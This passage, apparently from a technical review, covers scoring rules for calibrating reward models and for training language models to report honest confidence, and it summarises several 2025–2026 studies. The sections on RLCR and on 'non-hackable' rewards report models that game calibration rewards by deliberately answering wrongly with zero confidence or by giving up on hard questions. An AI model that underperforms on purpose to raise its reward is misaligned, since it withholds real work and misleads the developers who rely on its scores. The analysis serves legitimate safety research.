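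Testing on pairs avoids both the extra assumption and the conversion, but the order of the responses matters. If the evaluator always lists the chosen response first, the event being forecast (that the first response is preferred) happens every time, and no forecast below 100 percent can look calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore includes each pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

A low ECE may also result largely from recalibration. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8 percent for its reward model on part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, but it first fitted a logistic curve from score differences to probabilities on half of the test data. The figure therefore measures the error that remains after recalibration. Multiplying all reward differences by one positive number changes every probability without changing which response wins, so the raw ECE may not matter much to a developer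 who has suitable data for recalibration.

### Annotators from a different population

Calibration holds only for the population that supplied the labels. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, a well-trained model scores A 0.41 higher than B and forecasts a 0.6 probability that A is preferred. If the product then launches in a country where only 30 percent of people prefer A, the forecast is wrong, and the model still scores A higher even though most users there prefer B.

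Changing the scoring rule doesn't fix this. On the original labels, every strictly proper rule gives the lowest expected loss at 0.6, because that is the probability that an annotator prefers A. An improper rule could produce 0.3 here only by coincidence, and would then be wrong elsewhere. The theorems that limit the harm of bad forecasts for every user don't help either, because they apply only when users with unknown thresholds face the same events. Here the event has changed from "an annotator prefers A" to "a user prefers A".

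Information about the annotators can help. Suppose 90 percent of experts and 10 percent of beginners prefer A, and five eighths of the annotators were experts. This gives the overall rate of 60 percent. If the developer recorded who was an expert and knows that only a quarter of the new users are, the right forecast is

0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.3.

Without that record, the developer can't separate the groups. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same pairwise vote shares. The reweighting also assumes that experts in the new country share the preferences of the experts who labelled the data.

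### Pairwise-calibrated ensembles

Even a forecast for the right population doesn't settle what a language model should write. If 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, reinforcement learning on a single reward pushes the model toward A, and the 40 percent who prefer B lose out. Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models and weighting them so that the total weight of those that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. Developers can then train a separate language model on each reward and show users several answers, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

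An ensemble is called "pairwise calibrated" if the average squared gap between the two shares is small. This quantity is the Brier divergence averaged over pairs. The criterion is stricter than the usual notion of calibration, which lets errors on different pairs cancel out.

A small ensemble can, in principle, approximate the annotators' vote shares. If each of k reward models copies the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator, the share of models that prefer A has variance p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all annotators who prefer A. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so with 25 models the average squared gap between the two shares is at most 0.01 in expectation, however many annotators there are. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this form. They also prove that finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

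Another of their theorems limits how much weight an ensemble must give to extreme reward models, but the limit is weak when annotators disagree a lot. A reward model counts as extreme only if it disagrees with a random annotator more than β times as often as the best possible one does, plus a margin. The theorem limits the total weight of such models to 1/(β − 1). In their most contested dataset, even the best reward model would disagree with 37 percent of the votes, so no model can be extreme once β reaches 2.7. For any smaller β, the limit is more than half the total weight.

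Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first reward model to the vote shares with squared error, fit each later model to the remaining errors, and recompute the ensemble weights after every addition. Starting from Llama-3-8B, they trained eight models this way on each of four datasets. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single model that always votes for the majority. If a share v of annotators votes with the majority on a pair, that model's squared error is (1 − v)². Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this on new prompts in all four datasets, and the gains mostly ended at about six models.

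This benchmark is easy to beat. A forecaster who always predicts 50 percent has a squared error of (v − 0.5)². Subtracting the best majority-picker's error, (1 − v)², leaves v − 0.75, so this uninformed forecaster does better wherever the average majority share is below 75 percent.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of always saying 50%, relative to the best majority-picker |
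|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

Two equally weighted reward models that always disagree are equivalent to a forecast of 50 percent for every comparison. The results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence that the ensembles learned how people disagree. The Reddit result is stronger evidence, though that dataset is the smallest. PersonalLLM uses scores from other models in place of human annotators.

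The more useful comparison would be with a single Bradley-Terry model whose output is read as a probability. Such a model can give 60 percent, so it avoids the limit of a predictor that only picks the majority's choice. It could match an ensemble's forecasts wherever a single set of rewards reproduces the vote shares.

An ensemble can fit preferences better than a single Bradley-Terry model when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Three equally weighted reward models, one for each group, can reproduce these shares exactly, while a Bradley-Terry model trained with the log score on all three pairs equally often predicts 50 percent for every pair.

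Small panels also make any of these forecasts hard to evaluate. If the true split is 60 to 40 and four people vote on each pair, chance adds 0.24/4 = 0.06 to the average squared error, even for a perfect forecast. The expected addition is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, but it makes their absolute errors look worse than they are.

For a population split 30 to 70, a developer could keep the reward models and change only their weights, using a modest number of votes from the new users. This takes less compute than retraining the models, and it works if the ensemble already represents the new users' views. An ensemble that matches the original annotators' votes may not represent those views, because very different sets of reward models can match the votes equally well.

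## Rewarding a correct answer and an accurate confidence together

Unlike a forecaster estimating the risk that a lesion is malignant, a language model that answers a question and states its confidence can change the event it is forecasting, because it picks the answer whose correctness it forecasts. A strictly proper scoring rule makes an honest confidence the best report for any given answer, but it may also give a bad answer a better expected score than a good one.

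Suppose the model's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the model's only reward is minus the Brier score. Giving that answer with 60 percent confidence earns −0.24 on average. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. Under the log score, the two rewards are −0.67 and 0.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried the Brier version on a model they had already trained to answer accurately. The model soon began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both a perfect 0.00.

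### Adding a reward for correctness

Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and then subtracts the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer,

−q² for a wrong one.

The extra point does not depend on q, so honesty is still the best policy for any given answer. If the answer is right with probability p, an honest model expects to earn

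p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

With the log score in place of the Brier score, the honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is p minus the entropy of p. The slope is 1 − ln((1 − p)/p). It is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and the expected reward stays below zero until p is about 0.65. The table also includes a Brier penalty of double weight, for which the expected reward is 2p² − p.

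| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Brier penalty, doubled | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model can always get to the top row by answering wrongly on purpose. With the log penalty, doing so earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the model has less than a 65 percent chance of being right. With the doubled Brier penalty, the cutoff is 50 percent.

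For every proper rule, the honest model's expected reward is a convex function of p, its chance of answering correctly. Between 0 and the model's best chance, the expected reward is therefore highest at one of the two ends, so partial sabotage is never the best option. The model maximizes its expected reward by trying as hard as possible on some questions and deliberately answering the others wrong.

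### How heavy the penalty can be

Let k be the weight on the penalty S. When p rises slightly, the honest report rises too, but a small change in the report makes almost no difference near the optimum. The slope of the honest model's expected reward is therefore

1 − k · [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

As p rises, the penalty for a correct answer falls and the penalty for a wrong one grows, so the term in brackets is largest at p = 0. A better answer never lowers the expected reward if and only if

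k · [S(0, 1) − S(0, 0)] ≤ 1.

In other words, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when both are given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove an equivalent condition, although the derivative at the end of their proof has the wrong sign and omits the bonus for a correct answer.

At p = 0 the bracket is 1 for the Brier score, so any weight up to 1 is safe, but it is infinite for the log score, so no positive weight is safe. A small weight does, however, limit the problem to a small range of p. With weight k, the expected reward under the log score falls as p rises only while p is below 1/(1 + e^(1/k)), which is 12 percent for k = 0.5 and about 1 in 22,000 for k = 0.1.

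The threshold representation explains the difference between the two scores. S(0, 1) adds up the losses of users who fail to rely on a correct answer. A wrong answer causes no such losses, so the bonus for correctness has to be large enough to cancel the advantage a model would gain by answering wrongly. The losses total 1 under the Brier score but are infinite under the log score, which puts enormous weight on users who would rely on an answer with almost no chance of being right.

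If evaluators clip the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, the bracket is at most ln 999, or about 6.9. A log penalty is then safe if its weight is at most 0.14 per point of bonus.

Damani and colleagues conclude that their method works with any bounded proper rule. Boundedness is sufficient but not necessary. The condition does not limit the penalty for a confident wrong answer, so a rule can be safe even if that penalty is infinite.

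### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence that the answer was correct.

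They compared RLCR with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In another comparison, they added a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether the first model's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six datasets the models had not trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE |
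|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate judge | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration penalty cost little or no accuracy. With about 1,000 test questions, a difference of 0.9 percentage points is well within chance.

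Most of RLCR's large improvement in the Brier score could have come from replacing "100 percent" with one realistic number. A model that is right 63 percent of the time and always reports 100 percent confidence scores 0.37, which is what the correctness reward produced. Always reporting 63 percent would have scored 0.23. The rest of the improvement came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which RLCR did moderately well. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the model trained with the correctness reward.

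The separate judge is a more demanding comparison, and RLCR beat it only slightly on HotpotQA. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR had the same ECE as the judge (0.10) and was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its advantage was that it needed one model instead of two. RLCR's accuracy (72.7 percent) was again almost the same as with the correctness reward (72.9 percent).

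RLCR remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Its average ECE of 0.21 is high, and when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100 percent. Averages also hide some cases where a model looks well calibrated by coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only for correctness reported 85 to 100 percent confidence on everything, which looked well calibrated because every method was right about 90 percent of the time.

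Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis of what might be wrong. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results also held for two other models. RLCR lowered the HotpotQA ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. For both models, RLCR's accuracy was within a point of the accuracy with the correctness reward.

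### When a log penalty led to deliberate errors

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction about the log score with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, with a confidence of 0. A good player is right about a third of the time, well below the 65 percent cut-off.

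With the Brier penalty, the model reached an accuracy of 34.4 percent and an ECE of 0.02. With the log penalty, it answered "−1" almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect.

On HotpotQA, however, Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate errors with the log penalty, and accuracy was 59.5 percent, against 62.1 percent with the Brier penalty. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning only reinforces behavior that the model already produces sometimes. The instructions for the guessing game offered a wrong answer, but on an ordinary question the model would have to produce a bad answer with zero confidence by chance before training could make that combination more common. If its chance of being right is above 27 percent, small improvements in its answers also raise the expected reward, even where switching to a wrong answer with zero confidence would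 raise it more.

### Rewarding Doubt and fixed answers

Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the confidence reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a log reward with no bonus for correctness, which would make giving up optimal if the model could choose its answer. But the model generates its answer first, and training then treats that answer as part of the question. The reward applies only to the tokens that state the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model cannot improve its score by changing the answer, so strict propriety is enough.

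The paper clips the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the reward finite. Its printed formula for wrong answers would still give an infinite penalty for a confidence of 10, but its text describes the clipping correctly.

Under this reward, the model should state 10 rather than 9 only if the answer has more than a 97.8 percent chance of being right. With a Brier reward, the cut-off would be 95 percent. The choice of rule therefore affects what a stated 10 means to a reader, even when the model always gives the report with the highest expected reward.

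Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. A right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one 86 percent of the time, up from 59 percent. A small classifier that used the model's internal activations was about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019, but somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

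The same method lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.08 on QAMPARI, where each question has several correct answers and the model was right only about a quarter of the time. A log reward that also applied to the answers would have created a strong incentive to give up on answering such questions correctly.

The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on TriviaQA, the model's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On common-sense questions it did not improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after), although the model's confidences separated right from wrong answers better than before.

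Holding the answer fixed removes the model's incentive to make it worse, but training can still affect accuracy because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. Accuracy fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 66.6 to 65.0 percent, and rose slightly for some other models. The method's main drawback is that it cannot teach the model to answer better, so developers need a separate round of training for that.

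Damani and colleagues ran a similar procedure with a Brier reward, starting from their correctness-trained model. Accuracy held at 62.0 percent, but the ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that training for correctness first may have given the model a poor starting point for learning calibration. The experiment gives some support for training correctness and calibration together.

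### Averaging over thresholds for abstaining

RLCR begins with a scoring rule and adds a bonus. One can also begin with the users' decisions and derive the whole reward from them. Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

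which is positive exactly when p is above t. The number t is the threshold at which a user would want an answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put the threshold t in the prompt and drew a new value for every training question. The model did not learn to use t and refused about equally often at every threshold, including t = 0, where refusing makes no sense.

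They then had the model state a confidence q instead, and calculated what it would have scored at every threshold t if it had answered whenever q was at least t. The reward is the average of these scores, so the model never needs to know t. Before averaging, they rescaled the quiz so that a correct answer always scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 2t − 1. This does not change the best decision at any threshold, but it limits the stakes at high thresholds.

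If the thresholds are spread evenly, a correct answer with confidence q earns 1 for thresholds below q and 2t − 1 for those above it:

q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt, for t from q to 1, = 2q − q².

A correct answer earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². These are the same rewards as in RLCR. Averaging over evenly spread users therefore gives the Brier penalty the same weight as RLCR does, which is 1, the largest safe weight.

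Without the rescaling, averaging the quiz over evenly spread thresholds gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is a different reward, with no limit on the penalty for a confident error.

Wu and colleagues also tried a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is the log score's weight. They cut it off at ε and 1 − ε so that its total is finite. The resulting reward is

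ln(q/ε) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) for a correct answer,

ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) for a wrong one,

with q clipped to the same range. Both equal 0 at the lowest confidence, so a deliberate error never pays better than an honest attempt. The averaging has produced a clipped log penalty together with the smallest bonus that makes it safe.

### Results on hard mathematics problems

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as those in a well-known American competition. They also tested the training algorithm's "critic", a network trained to predict each response's reward by minimizing squared error. The critic's prediction can serve as a confidence, and the answering model gets no reward for making it accurate.

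SNR gain compares correct with wrong answers across all thresholds from 0 to 1 to measure how well abstaining would reduce errors. A model with confidence q answers at a fraction q of evenly spread thresholds, so SNR gain is the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in right answers to average confidence in wrong ones. The last column shows this ratio.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Smoothed ECE | Confidence ratio, right to wrong |
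|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.518 | 0.560 | 1.1 |
| Even thresholds (Brier) | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.177 | 2.2 |
| Truncated log density | 36.4% | 0.179 | 0.174 | 3.0 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.141 | 0.061 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.208 | 0.160 | 1.2 |

Both confidence rewards greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy. These results do not fairly compare the Brier and log scores, because Wu and colleagues used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm for the log version, which they found was more stable with it.

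The confidence ratio, on which the small model looks far better than GPT-5, is also not a proper score. Dividing every confidence by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. A model can raise it by stating 1 percent instead of an honest 30 percent on every question it finds difficult, because this lowers its average confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. The log version's higher ratio may therefore partly reflect underconfidence on hard problems. The Brier score is a safer guide, though it also depends on how many problems each model solves.

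The critic had the best calibration on these problems but did badly on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model trained with even thresholds did better there, with a smoothed ECE of 0.459, down from 0.821 before training. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451) but worse than Grok-4 (0.307), though Wu and colleagues call it on par with both. The small model answered only 6 percent of these questions correctly, so its ECE suggests that its confidence still averaged around 50 percent. Some of the skill transferred, but a user who trusted the model's stated confidence would have made many mistakes.

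They also extended the method to each step of a solution. Training data show only whether the final answer is right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number before scoring it. Multiplying them hides overconfidence in each step, since ten steps at 80 percent give a product of only 11 percent. Using the lowest confidence worked better for individual steps, because the model could then express doubt about the whole answer only by giving at least one step a low confidence. Even so, the step confidences were worse calibrated than those of several larger models without this training.

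### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid deliberate errors in general. They write the reward for a correct answer as f(q) and the reward for a wrong one as g(q), and call the pair "non-hackable" if it meets three requirements:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
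- The true probability is the best confidence to state.
- An honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

The weak form of the definition also allows the rewards to stay the same. The ordinary correctness reward meets the weak form because it never gives a reason to answer wrongly. It also gives no reason to state an honest confidence, so a developer who wants calibration needs the strict form.

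For smooth rewards, their first theorem reduces the weak requirements to two conditions. The pair must have the threshold representation of a proper rule, with nonnegative weights, and f must be at least as large as g as q approaches 0, which restates the limit on the penalty's weight. If the weights are positive everywhere, the reward is non-hackable in the strict sense.

Tan and colleagues' result covers the same rewards as RLCR's. They describe theirs as more general because the bonus for correctness may vary with the confidence, but any such variation can be moved into the scoring rule, which leaves a constant bonus.

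Under the equivalence theorem, a reward is non-hackable in the weak sense if and only if it is a weighted total of the quiz rewards over all thresholds, plus a constant for correct answers that is at least as large as the constant for incorrect ones. This helps explain why a deliberate error can't raise a model's expected reward. Stating zero confidence is equivalent to refusing at every threshold, which scores zero in the quiz. An honest model answers only at thresholds where its expected reward is positive, so its expected quiz total can't be negative.

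Tan and colleagues tested a reward called the "Brier-log hybrid", which is the reward the original quiz gives for evenly spread thresholds without the rescaling. It replaces the Brier penalty in RLCR with the rule for evenly spread users who each lose 1 from a miss. Its penalty for a confident error has no limit, yet it is non-hackable.

### Deliberate errors on real questions

Tan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows its accuracy after training with six of their rewards on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, and on a version of HotpotQA in which some necessary paragraphs are missing. When the model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

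| Reward | Errors pay below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier penalty, weight 2 | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty, weight 1 | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty, weight 0.19 | 1.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
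| Brier-log hybrid | Never | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

Deliberate errors are also a problem in practice. With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. As the theory predicts, the model gave up mainly on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and on DeepMath it gave up entirely.

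Developers could find it hard to notice that a model has given up on the hardest questions, because overall accuracy can still rise if training improves the model on most questions.

The log penalty with a weight of 0.19 fails the definition but did no visible harm. Raising the chance of being right lowers the expected reward only when that chance is below 1 in 203. Tan and colleagues chose the weight so that clipping the confidence at 1 in 203 would make the reward fully safe.

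The theory shows when deliberate errors would increase the expected reward, but not when a model will learn to make them. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the model trained with the correctness reward solved 32 percent of the hard problems, well below both cut-offs. Yet the doubled Brier penalty left that accuracy at 32 percent, and the log penalty lowered it only to 27 percent. Most BigMath problems were easier, so giving up would have increased the expected reward only on a minority that the model first had to recognize. That may explain the difference from DeepMath, where the model had close to an even chance of solving even the easy problems, but Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

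### Overconfidence and effort under safe rewards

Safe rewards still differ in which errors of confidence they penalize most. Tan and colleagues constructed a family of rewards that ranges from tolerating overconfidence to tolerating underconfidence. On the overconfident side, the threshold weight is proportional to 1/(1 + kq), so it falls as the threshold rises. Overstating a probability misleads users with higher thresholds, which have less weight, so the reward penalizes it less than understating the probability by the same amount. On the other side, the weight is proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − q)), which rises with the threshold. RLCR's constant weight is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid, with a weight of 1/(1 − q), is at the underconfident end.

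A model that could state its exact chance of being right would give the same confidences under all the strict versions, but real models did not. Those trained toward the overconfident end generally overstated their confidence more, and those trained with the correctness reward overstated it most. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. These results support choosing the weights to suit the users even when the reward already gives an incentive for honesty.

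Training with a non-hackable reward can still go badly wrong. On DeepMath, accuracy was 33 percent with the hybrid and 53 percent with the correctness reward, even though deliberate errors never increase the reward under the hybrid. The definition of non-hackable describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

Part of the problem may be that safe rewards can give little incentive to improve on hard questions. If a model raises its chance of being right from 5 to 10 percent, its expected reward rises by 0.05 under the correctness reward, 0.0075 under RLCR and 0.004 under the hybrid. For a rise from 40 to 50 percent, which is closer to the DeepMath problems, the gains are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.06. The gains follow the same order as the three accuracies, but the differences hardly seem large enough to explain a drop of 20 percentage points.

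A developer who worries that a model will put too little effort into hard questions can give the Brier penalty a weight below 1. With a weight of one half, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5 to 10 percent increases the expected reward by 0.029, almost four times as much as under RLCR. The best confidence to state is still the true probability, but the penalty for misstating it is half as large relative to the reward for a correct answer.

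## Experiments that train language models on different scoring rules

Damani and colleagues needed a bonus for correctness because a language model that answers questions can sometimes raise its reward by answering badly on purpose. A model that forecasts the news cannot change whether an event happens, so developers can reward its probability alone. Reporting the true probability is then the best policy under every strictly proper scoring rule. Training stops well short of that policy, so the choice of rule may still affect the finished model.

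### Five rules and one training setup

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, five times, each time with a different scoring rule as the reward. The rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50 percent.

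The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One asked whether the Trump administration would announce before March 2026 that it was ending or suspending its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports. The researchers gave the model summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and it reasoned in writing before giving a probability. They trained on 7,076 questions and tested on another 965, of which 28.5 percent resolved as "yes".

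The starting model, data, learning rate and number of training steps were the same for all five rules. Each model trained for 200 steps with batches of 32, which covered at most 6,400 questions, less than the full training set.

### Why the same optimum gives different updates

For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts. The training method, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight from each forecast's reward to get that forecast's "advantage". Training makes a forecast, along with the reasoning that led to it, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

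Suppose a group has three forecasts of 2, 20 and 60 percent, and the event happens. Under the log score, their rewards are −3.91, −1.61 and −0.51, which average −2.01, so the 20 percent forecast has an advantage of +0.40. Under the Brier score, the rewards are −0.96, −0.64 and −0.16, which average −0.59, so the same forecast has an advantage of −0.05.

| Reward | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 60% |
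|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −1.90 | +0.40 | +1.50 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.42 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Brier | −0.37 | −0.05 | +0.43 |
| Spherical | −0.34 | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.28 |

After this one event, log training makes the 20 percent forecast more likely and Brier training makes it less likely. The log penalty for the 2 percent forecast is so large that the group's average score falls below the score of the 20 percent forecast. Beta(8,8) scores the 2 percent and 20 percent forecasts almost the same, because it gives almost no weight to users with thresholds between 2 and 20 percent.

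If the true probability is 20 percent, the advantages averaged over both outcomes are −0.09, +0.21 and −0.12 for the three forecasts under the log score, and +0.03, +0.06 and −0.10 under the Brier score. Both scores reinforce the honest forecast most, as a strictly proper rule must. But the Brier score also slightly reinforces the forecast of 2 percent, while the log score discourages it. Such differences would disappear if training continued until the model always reported the true probability.

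The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it makes the size of the update depend on which forecasts the model samples. In the example, the log rewards have a standard deviation of 1.42 if the event happens and 0.38 if it does not, so the division would shrink the rare, heavy penalties most. The 2 percent forecast would then have an average advantage of +0.50 and the honest forecast only +0.40, so training would favor exaggeration even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

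### What the five models learned

The researchers sampled five forecasts from each model for every test question and scored all of them. Lower scores in the table are better except for AUC, which measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above those that did not.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
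| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (base model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Always forecasting 28.5 percent would give a Brier score of 0.204. The base model already scored better than that, and training with the log or Brier score more than doubled the margin.

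Training on the score a developer cares about did not always produce the best model by that score. It did for the log and Brier scores, but the Brier-trained model had a better spherical score than the model trained on the spherical score, and the log-trained model had a better Beta(2,8) score than the model trained on Beta(2,8). The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained models.

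Beta(8,8) may be a poor training reward for this kind of question. Most of the events did not happen, so a good forecaster often needs to choose between low probabilities, but the rule gives a threshold of 5 percent about 1/110,000 of the weight it gives to 50 percent. Turtel and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every reward instead of tuning it for each one. That rate may have suited some rules better than others, so their results compare the rules only under that setup.

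### Log against Brier

All five trained models have significantly better Brier scores than the base model, at least at the 5 percent level, but the significance tests do not compare the trained models with each other. The Brier-trained model's Brier score is only 0.0005 better than the log-trained model's. Even if the two models' scores on a question typically differed by just 0.05, the average difference over 965 questions would have a standard error of 0.0016, about three times that gap.

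The gap in ECE is larger, but chance also affects it. If forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.03 on this many questions.

The main experiment also has only one training run per rule. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each. The table gives the averages, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses.

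| | Log-trained | Brier-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1651 (0.1638–0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635–0.1682) |
| Log score | 0.5126 (0.5096–0.5184) | 0.5242 (0.5195–0.5268) |
| ECE | 0.0426 (0.0312–0.0632) | 0.0655 (0.0589–0.0732) |
| AUC | 0.7395 (0.7354–0.7431) | 0.7395 (0.7331–0.7521) |

In the repeat, the Brier-trained models no longer led on the Brier score or AUC. Only the log score separated the two groups completely, with every log-trained run ahead of every Brier-trained run. If the choice of reward made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The repeat is modest evidence that log training improves the log score, and weaker evidence that it improves calibration. It gives no reason to expect a better Brier score from Brier training.

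The experiment also did not test the log score's most distinctive feature, its unlimited penalty, because Turtel and colleagues clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. This limited the penalty for a valid forecast to about 6.9 and meant that users with thresholds below 1 in 1,000 had no influence on training.

Clipping the forecast at both ends keeps the rule proper, but capping only the penalty does not. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains language models to forecast events, acknowledges that its log option has this problem. The option applies a floor of 0.001 only to the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

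Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the dataset. This gives them no obvious reason to favor one scoring rule over another, but an independent replication on other questions would be useful, especially since the study covers only one base model.

### Bias, information and noise

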